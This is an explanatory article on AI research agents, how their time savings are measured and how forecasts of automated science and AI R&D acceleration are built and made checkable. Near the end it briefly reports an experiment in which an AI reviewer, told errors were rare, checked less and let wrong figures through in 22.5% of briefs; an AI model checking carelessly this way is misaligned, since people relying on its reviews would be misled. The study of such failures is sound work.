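# AI agents in scientific research: measured productivity gains and forecasts of automation

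## What research agents do and what it means to automate science

A research agent is a large language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to generate text) that plans and carries out several steps of a research task using tools such as literature search, computer code or simulation software. Scientists use research agents to review literature, analyse data, draft papers and prove theorems. Early examples ran chemistry experiments in 2023. By 2026 AI companies were selling ready-made agents to laboratories, and many people now forecast that agents will soon automate much of science. Speeding up single tasks does not necessarily speed up science as a whole, though reports of large time savings on such tasks make the forecast seem plausible.

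The term "research agent" covers very different kinds of software. Beneventano, Neumarker and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Systems for Academic Research Automation*, survey only systems whose main product is scholarly text, but even these vary widely. Some write a single section with citations, while others produce whole literature reviews, complete papers or peer reviews. Agents are defined by how they work. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, describes a system that can break a goal into subtasks, search for information, choose and run tools, inspect the intermediate output, identify errors and change its plan. AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, does none of this. People give it a problem in a fixed format and it returns a prediction. *Quo Vadis?* (2026) similarly separates agents from AI assistants, because agents take on longer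 tasks with more autonomy and may divide them among specialised sub-agents.

### One request, from plan to report

Suppose a cancer researcher has measured gene activity in two hundred tumours and wants to know which genes are more active in tumours from patients who relapsed, and whether earlier studies point to the same genes. The researcher types the request in plain language into Claude Science, a desktop application from the AI company Anthropic that connects its language model, Claude, to an analysis environment on the researcher's computer. Anthropic's documentation, *Claude Science*, and its launch announcement, *Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists, is now available* (2026), describe the stages such a request goes through.

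A coordinating agent drafts a plan to load the measurements, discard bad samples, compare the two groups of patients and look up the genes that stand out. The researcher approves each new folder, network address or remote computing job before Claude can use it. The agent then writes Python or R code, runs it in a sandbox (a closed-off part of the computer where a faulty program can do little damage) and fetches published data from scientific databases.

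The code's output goes back to the model, which uses it to choose the next step. Suppose twelve samples have labels that match no patient. A fixed script would stop or silently drop those samples, but an agent can look for the cause, find that one hospital numbered its patients differently, rewrite the code and run it again. It may repeat this loop many times before it reports. The report contains the figures, the code that made them, a plain-language description of the method and the full message history, so that someone else can repeat the analysis.

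While the work runs, a separate reviewer agent looks for wrong citations, numbers with no traceable origin and figures that do not match their code. It compares claims with the record of what ran but does not rerun the analysis, so it can miss an unsuitable statistical test that the agent ran properly and reported faithfully. Beneventano and colleagues argue more generally that criticism can improve a text, but only checking against something outside the text, such as data, code, proofs or experiments, can establish that the analysis behind it is valid. A person therefore still has to check the agent's work, and the hours spent verifying and correcting it (the checking time) must be subtracted from the time the agent saved.

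### Three degrees of automation

People use "automate" when an agent helps with a step, takes on a delegated task, or carries out a whole project. The amount of work left to the scientist differs greatly among these cases.

When an agent helps with one step of a project, the researcher still decides what to do next. Stephen Francis, an epidemiologist at the University of California, San Francisco, who studies the genetics of glioma, a type of brain tumour, told Mackenzie in *Early Verdicts on Claude Science* that the lab used the product for coding support and to search obscure databases for evidence on its genetic findings. The agent also listed possible next analyses, with references for each. Very often the list contained the three that Francis already had in mind and a couple of new ones. Some of these led nowhere, and Francis's team decided which to try.

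A delegated task is a bounded piece of work that the researcher hands over and gets back finished. *From AI for Science to Agentic Science* (2025) defines the boundary by who holds control. The human supplies the hypothesis and a fixed sub-goal, the agent chooses a sequence of actions to reach that sub-goal, and control then returns to the human. Jérôme Lecoq, a neuroscientist at the Allen Institute in Seattle, delegated long literature reviews in this way. Lecoq's agents read thousands of papers and store the central claim and key number from each in a database. Other agents write the review section by section and draw figures from the database, and each is paired with an agent that checks its accuracy and citations. According to Anthropic, such a review could once take Lecoq's team as long as two years, and Lecoq now has about ten of them.

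This may be an enormous speed-up, but Anthropic sells the product and doesn't report how many hours people spent building the system or checking the reviews. Lecoq told Mackenzie that the agents made occasional mistakes, so the researchers had to check the reviews carefully, and that the agents could not read papers behind a paywall. In *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a guide for mathematics and machine learning, the researcher gives the agent an idea, a plan and a list of approaches that have already failed, and the agent works on them for hours or days. The guide still calls for rigorous human review wherever the researcher needs a high degree of certainty.

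In a whole project, an agent takes a question to a finished result without human intervention. The clearest case is in mathematics. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI announced a broad range of new mathematical results from an internal model (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*). The release contained 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to OpenAI's account as reported in Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026). Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems and that the model made headway on roughly 9% of them, solving 63% of those 372 in full and special cases of another 27%. An average result used about three hours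 of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which they price very roughly at $100 to $1,000. About 42% of the results came with a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day over a sign error, and 14 other proofs needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal at the frontier of mathematics.

Even here people chose the problems and wrote the prompts. They did more in an earlier OpenAI release, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, where the model found the arguments and people then worked with it to turn them into manuscripts. King rates scientific autonomy on a scale from 0 to 5. At level 4 a system runs its own research programme, while people set the high-level goals, the resources and the ethical limits. Only at level 5 does it also identify the important problems and invent new concepts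 and experimental methods. A forecast that agents will "automate science" could refer to either level, and at level 4 scientists would still need to decide what is worth finding out.

A single product can have different degrees of autonomy depending on the task and how people use it. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) presents a system that a scientist can steer or leave to choose and pursue its own hypotheses. In *ZGCM-1* (2026), nine contributors to a language model for mathematics and web search scored how much autonomy AI had in 11 categories of their research and development tasks, on a five-level scale. They rated running experiments and deploying models at level 4, where the AI plans and executes within goals that people set, and designing the model's architecture and learning algorithm at level 2. These scores are one team's opinions of its own workflow, but their spread is a good reason to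 assess autonomy task by task. The degree of autonomy also does not determine the quality of the research. King notes that a closed-loop system with narrow limits may make an important discovery while a fully autonomous one produces trivial or incorrect work.

### How the tools developed

Attempts to automate discovery are much older than language models. King traces them to DENDRAL, a Stanford project of the 1960s and 1970s that inferred the structure of molecules from chemical data, and to Adam, a robot that King and colleagues built in the 2000s to form and test hypotheses about yeast genes. Language models made such automation far more general. In 2023 chemists connected them to laboratory tools in systems such as ChemCrow and Coscientist. Gabe Gomes, Daniil Boiko and Robert MacKnight designed Coscientist at Carnegie Mellon University, which says the system used models including GPT-4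 to carry out the full range of the experimental process. Paper-writing systems followed in 2024. The best known, The AI Scientist, took an idea through code and analysis to a manuscript and a simulated peer review. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) puts its cost at about $15 a paper. The "deep research" products of 2025 brought agents to a much wider public. A user asks a question, and the agent searches repeatedly, reads what it finds and writes a report with sources. The science workbenches of 2026 put search, code, databases and computing power into one program. OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind, a model for research and drug discovery, in April, and Anthropic followed with Claude Science on 30 June (Poltorak, 2026, *Researchers say Anthropic's release of Claude Science will help*).

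### Five links from a faster task to a forecast

An argument that starts from measured time savings and ends in a forecast of automated science has five links:

1. A research task takes fewer human hours with an agent than without one.
2. Researchers gain hours over their working week.
3. Researchers finish more research of the same quality.
4. Science moves faster.
5. Forecasts of wide automation gain support.

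Even a very fast agent may not shorten a task, because people also spend time checking and repairing its work. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. On average, the scientists followed up about a third of their requests by asking for clarification, checking or revision. ChatGPT may still have saved them time, but measuring only the time to an agent's first answer will overstate the saving.

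Even if an agent makes a task faster after counting the time spent checking its work, the researcher's week may hardly change, because the time saved depends on how much of the week the task took. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) analysed 207,000 research sessions, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) reports the company's estimate that researchers spend 27.6% of their time on data analysis, or about eleven hours of a forty-hour week. An agent that made data analysis ten times faster would free about ten of those hours, and one that made it a thousand times faster would free about eleven. Saving time in most of the other twenty-nine hours would require an agent that is good at other tasks.

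Researchers may use the time they save with AI to start more projects without finishing more papers. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 400 social scientists received access to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and a control group did not. After six months, the group with access had started 14% more empirical projects but had not submitted or posted more papers. Six months is short for a social science paper, so the extra papers may come later. The new projects may also be competing with existing ones for the researchers' limited time to think and write. A survey of more than 600 scientists is consistent with this second explanation. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, found that the scientists reported saving nearly seven hours a week with AI and put most of that time back into research, but also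 had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses.

More finished research speeds up science only if other people can tell which results are right and build on them. Kong and colleagues describe a system called FARS that produced 100 papers in 228 hours, but they conclude from their survey of the area that AI produces plausible research faster than it can show the research to be correct. Physical experiments also slow progress in laboratory subjects, and Codreanu and colleagues find that the bottleneck moves to experiments and validation as computational work gets easier. Their respondents also reported a shift toward safer questions. If that shift is real, the number of sound papers could rise without any increase in important findings.

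Faster science does not by itself justify a forecast of wide automation, though people easily move from one to the other without an argument. DNA sequencing machines made biology much faster and still left biologists with plenty to do. To support the forecast, the speed has to come from agents taking over more and more kinds of research work, in different fields, with less direction from people. Success in mathematics is some evidence of this, but it is limited because proof checkers can settle by computer whether a mathematical argument holds, and they can't do the same for a claim about a drug or a battery.

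The forecast could still be right if a link in this chain fails. An agent can complete a whole project without first saving anybody hours, and OpenAI's mathematical results, as finished research, bear directly on the third link. Forecasters also use other evidence, such as time horizons, which measure how long a task (in human working time) an agent can complete at a stated success rate. So a trial that finds no extra papers removes one reason to expect wide automation, but does not show that it will not happen.

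## What has been forecast, and how to make a forecast checkable

The forecasts with the nearest dates are about AI research, the work of designing, training and testing AI models. Forecasts about medicine, chemistry or science as a whole tend to have later dates and vaguer wording.

### The main forecasts

On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicted that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will likely arrive during 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, define this as roughly the point at which an AI company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. That work would include the desk work of every science. Three months earlier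 Daniel Kokotajlo, the member of the group who expected the fastest progress, gave only even odds of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reports that Sentinel, another forecasting group, moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

OpenAI has set two targets, an automated research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. By its own measurements, it met the first. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition sets no minimum success rate and no limit on how much help the system may need. In the six months before the report, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks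 that would take a person four to eight hours. Human interns need help too, so this doesn't refute OpenAI's claim, but the same definition would have let the company declare the goal met earlier or later.

The US government's Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025, aims to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade. The Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025) describes the programme as a national initiative to build the world's most powerful scientific platform. Zhang's *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (2026) reported that the programme's head, Darío Gil, was promoting an "Internet of Science" and rejecting reports that his office had diverted research funds to the programme. The doubling target has a deadline, but "productivity" could mean papers, patents, or useful results per dollar, and one could rise while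 another falls.

In the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicted that AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. Those 5 to 10 years begin only when "powerful AI" exists, which Amodei thought could happen as early as 2026. The forecast therefore has no fixed deadline, and people can disagree about whether the period has begun.

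Sceptics often accept that AI is improving but doubt that its effects will spread quickly. In the 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI would take decades to transform the economy, because organisations have to change how they work before they benefit from a new technology. Their view is partly compatible with the fast forecasts, because an AI company could have a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 while most hospitals and universities took many years to reorganise their research around such systems.

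### Extrapolating the length of tasks

Many forecasts of automated research start from time horizons, which METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced in 2025. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, the length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts (a kind of average that gives less weight to very slow ones). An agent then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success, P, on a task that takes a person time t. In its simplest form the curve is:

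P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, because P equals one half when t equals h. The number b determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% time horizon is the task length at which the same curve gives a success rate of 80%.

A time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can do by how long they take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent with a two-hour horizon does not have even odds on every two-hour task. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

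Time horizon estimates depend heavily on the success rate chosen. In February 2026 METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 14.5 hours for 50% success and about one hour for 80%. The 50% figure was somewhat too high because of a statistical mistake. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes the correction, which cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. By May the best models were becoming too capable for METR's existing tasks, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours with those tasks were unreliable.

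On 20 November, METR published an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, say that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's earlier plot showed time horizons doubling every four months, and some capabilities are still growing exponentially. The models did worse on tasks that required judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

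Forecasting automation from horizons requires assuming that the doubling continues and choosing what length of task counts as automation. Suppose an agent's horizon is 16 hours, or two working days, and doubles every four months. It would reach a working month (160 hours) in about 13 months and a working year (2,000 hours) in about 28. If it doubled every five and a half months instead, it would take about 38 months to reach a working year. Changes to the assumed doubling time have already moved forecasts. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened it from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5. Kokotajlo's median date for an "Automated Coder", an AI that a leading company would value more than all its human software engineers, moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

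Errors in the horizons themselves matter less. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. A plausible systematic error could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. With a four-month doubling time, an error of that size would move the forecast date by only about five months. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks that took people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks that took them 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, so some of the early growth in horizons was less impressive than it looked. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rose fairly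 steadily with the logarithm of human time, as METR's method assumes.

Deciding what horizon would amount to automation is harder. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, call this a huge weakness of the method and doubt whether any finite horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder. METR warns against reading an eight-hour horizon as the ability to do any eight-hour job. Its tasks are self-contained, have clear success criteria and require little background knowledge. A two-hour task in METR's tests is one a new hire could do in two hours, and an experienced employee who knows the project might need much less time.

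### Nearly half of the tasks at OpenAI

Records of what agents do inside a company avoid some of these problems, because the tasks come from real work. On 18 November 2026 OpenAI published a second instalment of its *Research acceleration* (2026), subtitled *The jagged frontier*. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the estimated share of delegated research tasks that agents completed without human intervention rose between March and October. It went from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

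Success rates differed greatly by type of task. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded without help 79% of the time when they monitored training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time when they wrote code for running finished models and serving them to users. Part of the gap may arise because monitoring mostly involves watching for known kinds of trouble, while serving code has to fit into a large existing system. A researcher can therefore infer little from the 46% average about how likely an agent is to complete a particular task.

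These success rates support a forecast of automation better than METR's benchmark does, because they come from work that somebody wanted done. But OpenAI estimated task lengths instead of timing people, and it cautioned that researchers may have changed what they delegate. If they learned which tasks agents do well and delegated more of those, the success rate would rise even if the model stayed the same. They may also have delegated harder tasks of the same length, in which case the figures would understate the improvement.

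People still have to find and repair the failures, so the 46% doesn't measure time saved. It also doesn't mean that agents can do nearly half of a research project. If a project consisted of five such tasks in a row, each with an independent 46% chance of success, an agent would finish it without help about 2% of the time. Real failures aren't independent, and a person can usually repair one before the next step. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI's researchers still criticised the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop". When they discussed ideas behind the company's GPT-6 Astra model, they credited those ideas to people, but they said that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce key insights for training the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

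The technology writer Ramez Naam argues that such records undermine forecasts from benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the 80% horizons that benchmark trends imply with those Naam derives from data published by OpenAI and Google. For matching models, the benchmark horizons are 33 times as long as those from OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those from Google's. For the best models on 1 September, the trend implied an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times Naam's central estimate of about 12 minutes for work at OpenAI.

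A constant 33-fold gap would delay a forecast by about five doublings, or 20 months at four months each. Naam thinks the gap is growing, which would lengthen the delay. The comparison has weaknesses, some of which Naam discusses. The benchmark horizons are converted from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks, and METR did not measure them directly. Anthropic, which has published less detailed data, may be ahead of both companies. Some tasks that employees delegate may be impossible for anyone. METR's human times come from people new to each task, so an hour in METR's tests may represent less work than an hour at OpenAI. Even so, these differences would have to be very large to remove a 33-fold gap, and anyone who extrapolates METR's horizons to real research should explain how they allow for the gap.

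### Extrapolating faster research inside AI companies

A second method starts from how much AI has already sped up an AI company's research. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead introduced a version of it in August because they were unhappy with time horizons. They estimate "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, and extrapolate the growth of uplift minus 1. If engineers work 1.5 times as fast with AI, this value is 0.5. After three doublings it is 4, and the engineers work five times as fast. The method assumes that the growth stays exponential and that at some level of uplift a company would no longer need its human engineers.

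Much of the November forecast rests on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that AI capabilities at Anthropic were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI.) METR also saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration, and Lifland and colleagues conclude that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. They then used several methods to estimate when a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive:

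| What they extended | Estimated arrival | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste, or skill at choosing what to try | July or September 2027 | The recent pace continues, with no further speed-up from automation |
| Employees' estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 | The estimates are accurate and grow exponentially |
| The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 | The recent trend continues |
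| Research speed-up per point on the ECI | July or December 2027 | The gain per point keeps rising at a steady rate |
| Their full model, using only the runs that match the 1.7 estimate | February 2027 (median) | The model correctly describes how automation feeds back into progress |

The agreement among these results is weaker evidence than it appears, because the methods are not independent. Most of them rely on recent data from Anthropic, and an error in those data could move several dates at once. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says that much of that evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. No control group shows how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI. The speed-up is best established for capabilities that benchmarks measure clearly. The Rundown AI reports that METR put progress on those capabilities at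 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the forecasters' model gave less than a 4% chance of reaching the newly estimated 1.7-fold speed-up by November. Lifland and colleagues regard this mismatch as a reason to expect faster progress, and it may be, but it is also a reason to trust the model less. They looked for what had gone wrong but reached no firm conclusion.

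Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February, The Rundown AI reports. Claude counted as leading a task if it did most of the work from a broad prompt under human supervision. The estimate weights tasks by how long they would take a human, and it relies partly on Claude's own ratings. Moderate errors in those ratings would not erase such a large rise, but they could change a forecast that extends the trend for another year.

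### Expert judgement and its record

Expert judgement is useful when no trend fits the question, provided that experts who forecast well in the past continue to do so. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual AI progress. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within 6 months generally took 6 to 18 months. This is reason to take the companies' dates more seriously than many people do. It is weaker evidence about science in general, since company leaders know far more about their next models than about how fast a hospital can enrol patients.

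The AI Futures Project has also graded its own work. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed scenario of how AI might develop. The team wrote it with many numerical predictions because they found most claims about the future frustratingly vague. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) reported that numerical measures of AI progress had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace, which Lifland and Kokotajlo later revised to about 75%. They could measure this only because the scenario included numbers. Even so, many readers thought the team expected the most advanced AI by 2027. The team later explained that 2027 had been the single most likely year, and that their median dates, with even odds on either side, were somewhat later.

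### From AI research to other sciences

Much of the evidence for the fast forecasts comes from AI research, which is unusually easy for agents. An agent can write the code for an experiment, run it on a computer, read the score and try again the same night. Many of the results are easy to check automatically, which also helps to train the next model. Reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards successful attempts, has driven much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Newsroom America notes that this method is harder to use where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm.

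Results take a long time to confirm in most experimental sciences. Cells take days to grow, and an ecologist who misses the breeding season has to wait for the next one. An agent may design a clinical trial in an afternoon, but the trial can still take five years. Scientists in these fields also use methods that nobody has fully written down, and much of their data is in notebooks that no agent can search. METR expects time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks and has found that agents do worse on messy ones. The 46% at OpenAI is therefore poor evidence of how often an agent could complete a two-hour task in a cancer laboratory, though it is better evidence for the laboratory's data analysis, which uses similar code.

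Even in AI research, OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time as agents do the rest, and it names computing power as another limit. In the September report, high-level planning made up a tiny fraction of the text OpenAI's agents produced, and people still decided which ideas to pursue. If agents remain weak at such decisions in a field with fast feedback, they will probably be weaker in fields where a bad choice wastes a year.

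Forecasters who expect fast progress can reasonably reply that they don't need today's agents to be good at biology. They expect automated AI research to produce much more capable AI, which would then learn biology, design better experiments and build better robots to run them. Amodei acknowledged in his essay that experiments take time and data are scarce, but argued that a few discoveries drive much of the progress in biology and that many could have come sooner. Scientists knew of CRISPR, a bacterial immune mechanism, for about 25 years before they turned it into a tool for editing genes. A more capable system might have seen the possibility much earlier, even if experiments on cells took just as long.

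This argument makes fast progress in other sciences plausible, but it adds steps to the forecast. AI research has to become automated, the resulting systems have to be much better at other sciences, and laboratories and regulators have to allow their use. If, for illustration, each step had a 70% chance of happening by a given date, provided the earlier ones had happened, all three would have about a 34% chance of happening by then. Someone could therefore expect automated AI research by that date and still think automated biology will probably take longer.

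### A forecast that someone could check

The forecast that "AI agents will soon automate much of science" cannot be proved wrong in any year, because it gives no date and doesn't define "much." More precise forecasts can still be hard to check. The AI Futures Project gives a year for its Superhuman AI Researcher, but that milestone depends on whether a company would prefer to have all its AI or the world's best human researchers. Companies are unlikely to face that choice, so observers would have to guess which they would prefer.

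A checkable version of the vague sentence might read:

> In 2029 a public funder will choose 200 newly approved projects on battery materials and randomly assign half to research agents and half to human teams that use no agents. By 31 December 2031 the agents will have finished at least 50 of their 100 projects, from the approved question to a complete paper. People will have spent no more than a tenth as many hours on each of the 50, including checking and repairs, as the human teams spent on an average project. An independent laboratory will have reproduced the main result of each, and specialists who do not know who did the work will have rated the 50 papers at least as highly, on average, as the human teams' papers.

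Battery materials are a useful field for this purpose because the work combines computing with physical experiments, and no proof checker can confirm the results. A project counts as automated if an agent completes all of it with only a small allowance of human time. That allowance has to include the time technicians spend mixing chemicals or loading machines for the agent. Otherwise, a project could count as automated even if people did most of the laboratory work.

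Reproduction and blind rating prevent agents from meeting the target with a large number of plausible but worthless papers. The lottery prevents anyone from giving the agents only the easy projects. It also fixes the number of attempts in advance, which is needed to calculate a success rate. For example, OpenAI's progress on 372 mathematical problems has to be compared with the roughly 4,000 it tried.

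The forecaster should add a probability. If one person gives the battery forecast a 30% chance and another gives it 80%, the result can help settle their disagreement. One common method, the Brier score, squares the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the agents succeed, the first person scores 0.49 and the second 0.04. One result could be luck, so forecasters need many such questions before their scores mean much.

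A trial of 200 projects would be expensive, and if no funder runs it, the forecast should count as void. A smaller trial would cost less, but the forecast would be more likely to pass or fail by luck. The battery forecast is deliberately much narrower than "much of science". Anyone who believes the broad claim should be willing to write similar forecasts for a field that depends on patients and for one that depends on field data, perhaps with later dates.

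## How to measure the time an agent saves on one task

To settle the battery forecast, someone would have to count the hours people spent on each project with and without agents. The same count for a single task gives the task speed-up, which is the human hours the task takes without an agent divided by the human hours it takes with one, at equal quality. Agents sometimes fail, so the hours with an agent have to be an average that includes the failures:

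task speed-up = baseline hours / (set-up hours + checking hours + chance of failure × hours to redo)

The baseline is the time the task takes a person without the agent. Set-up time is the time spent writing instructions and gathering files. Small corrections count as checking. A failure is a result so poor that the person has to redo the task by hand.

Suppose a chemist needs the composition and lifetime of every battery in 300 papers, and collecting the numbers by hand takes 40 hours. With an agent, the chemist spends 1 hour on set-up and 8 hours comparing the agent's table with the papers. In one case out of five, the table is so unreliable that the chemist discards it and does the whole job by hand. The average time with the agent is 1 + 8 + 0.2 × 40 = 17 hours, a speed-up of 40/17, or about 2.4. If the agent ran for half an hour, the company that sells it could advertise a speed-up of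 80 by counting only that half-hour.

A faster agent would not save this chemist any time, because the chemist does other work while it runs. An agent that never failed would raise the speed-up to 40/9, or 4.4, if the chemist still checked its tables. With the failure rate unchanged, cutting the checking from 8 hours to 4, perhaps by having the agent mark the sentence each number came from, would raise the speed-up to 3.1. If the agent failed more than 77.5% of the time, the chemist would spend more time using it than doing the task without it.

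*GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of AI models on professional tasks, uses a similar calculation, in which an expert tries the model, reviews the result and does the task by hand if the result isn't good enough. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) gives the numbers for GPT-5. The experts took 404 minutes per task without AI. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes to produce a draft, reviewing it took 109 minutes, and graders preferred the draft to the expert's own work 39% of the time. If the expert redoes the other 61%, the speed-up is 404 / (4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404), or 1.12. Letting the expert try the model repeatedly raises the speed-up to 1.39. OpenAI's announcement said that leading models could do these tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts.

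The 1.12 speed-up is probably too low, because a draft can be good enough without being better than the expert's, and many bad drafts need only a repair. Lijo calculates that the speed-up would be 3.56 if no draft needed repair. The speed-up could not go much higher unless review got faster.

### Running a fair comparison

The researcher should choose the tasks before seeing any results, preferably from a list of work planned before the agent was introduced. In a note on task substitution, METR (2026) illustrates the reason with a software engineer who spends four hours a day writing four documents and four hours writing four pull requests (proposed changes to a program). AI halves the time for each pull request but doesn't speed up the documents. The engineer's old workload now takes six hours instead of eight, a speed-up of 1.33. But the engineer still works eight hours a day and now writes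 eight pull requests instead of four. This new workload would take twelve hours without AI, so measuring it gives a speed-up of 1.5.

Under METR's simplifying assumptions, the true gain in the value of the engineer's work lies between the speed-up on the old workload and the speed-up on the new one. The gap between them widens as AI gets better. If AI makes pull requests five times faster, the speed-up is 1.67 times on the old workload and 3 times on the new one. Some of the new work may be tasks nobody would have bothered to do by hand, such as building an elaborate dashboard for a small dataset. Such tasks can have enormous speed-ups but add very little to the research.

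The baseline should come from timing people as they work, because people remember durations badly. The people timed should be as skilled as those who will use the agent, because a baseline from slower outsiders would exaggerate the saving. After the tasks are listed, a coin flip should decide which ones people do with the agent. Otherwise, people will tend to give the agent the tasks it does well.

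The measurement also needs a quality standard, fixed in advance and applied to the finished work by someone who doesn't know which pieces involved an agent. Lijo imagines two analysts who ask a model for a one-page brief that would take 90 minutes by hand. One checks the draft against the companies' filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other likes the draft and sends it off after six minutes with both errors in it. If only time were measured, the second analyst would appear to have saved more.

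When a tool makes work faster but less accurate, Lijo divides the time saved by the increase in errors to find how long an error can take to fix before the tool stops being worthwhile. In an experiment, management consultants worked on a problem chosen to be hard for GPT-4. The group using GPT-4 took 26.2 minutes and got 60% of answers right, while the group without it took 37.7 minutes and got 84.5% right. GPT-4 saved 11.5 minutes per task but added 24.5 wrong answers per hundred tasks, so it was worth using only if somebody could find and undo a wrong answer in less than about 47 minutes. That seems unlikely in research, where other people may build on a wrong number for years.

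The time a task takes with an agent includes all human time spent on it, even the time a colleague later spends finding mistakes. The agent's running time counts only if the researcher waits for it. Checking usually takes the most time, and that time falls more slowly than the agent's error rate. Lijo models checking as a search in which each further minute is less likely to turn up an error. In this model, every tenfold fall in the error rate cuts checking time by the same number of minutes, as long as checking is still worthwhile. If an error takes five minutes to find on average, reducing the share of drafts with errors from 10% to 1% saves about 12 minutes of checking, and reducing it from 1% to 0.1% saves another 12.

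An agent can seem reliable before there is enough evidence to stop checking its work. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of an agent's drafts contain an error, someone needs to check about 300 drafts of the same kind and find no errors. Lijo also tested how too much trust affects checking, using an AI model as the reviewer. When the reviewer was told that 30% of the drafts contained a wrong figure, it caught them all. When it was told that only 3% did, it checked much less and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of the briefs. People may behave differently, but they also have less reason to check when they believe errors are rare.

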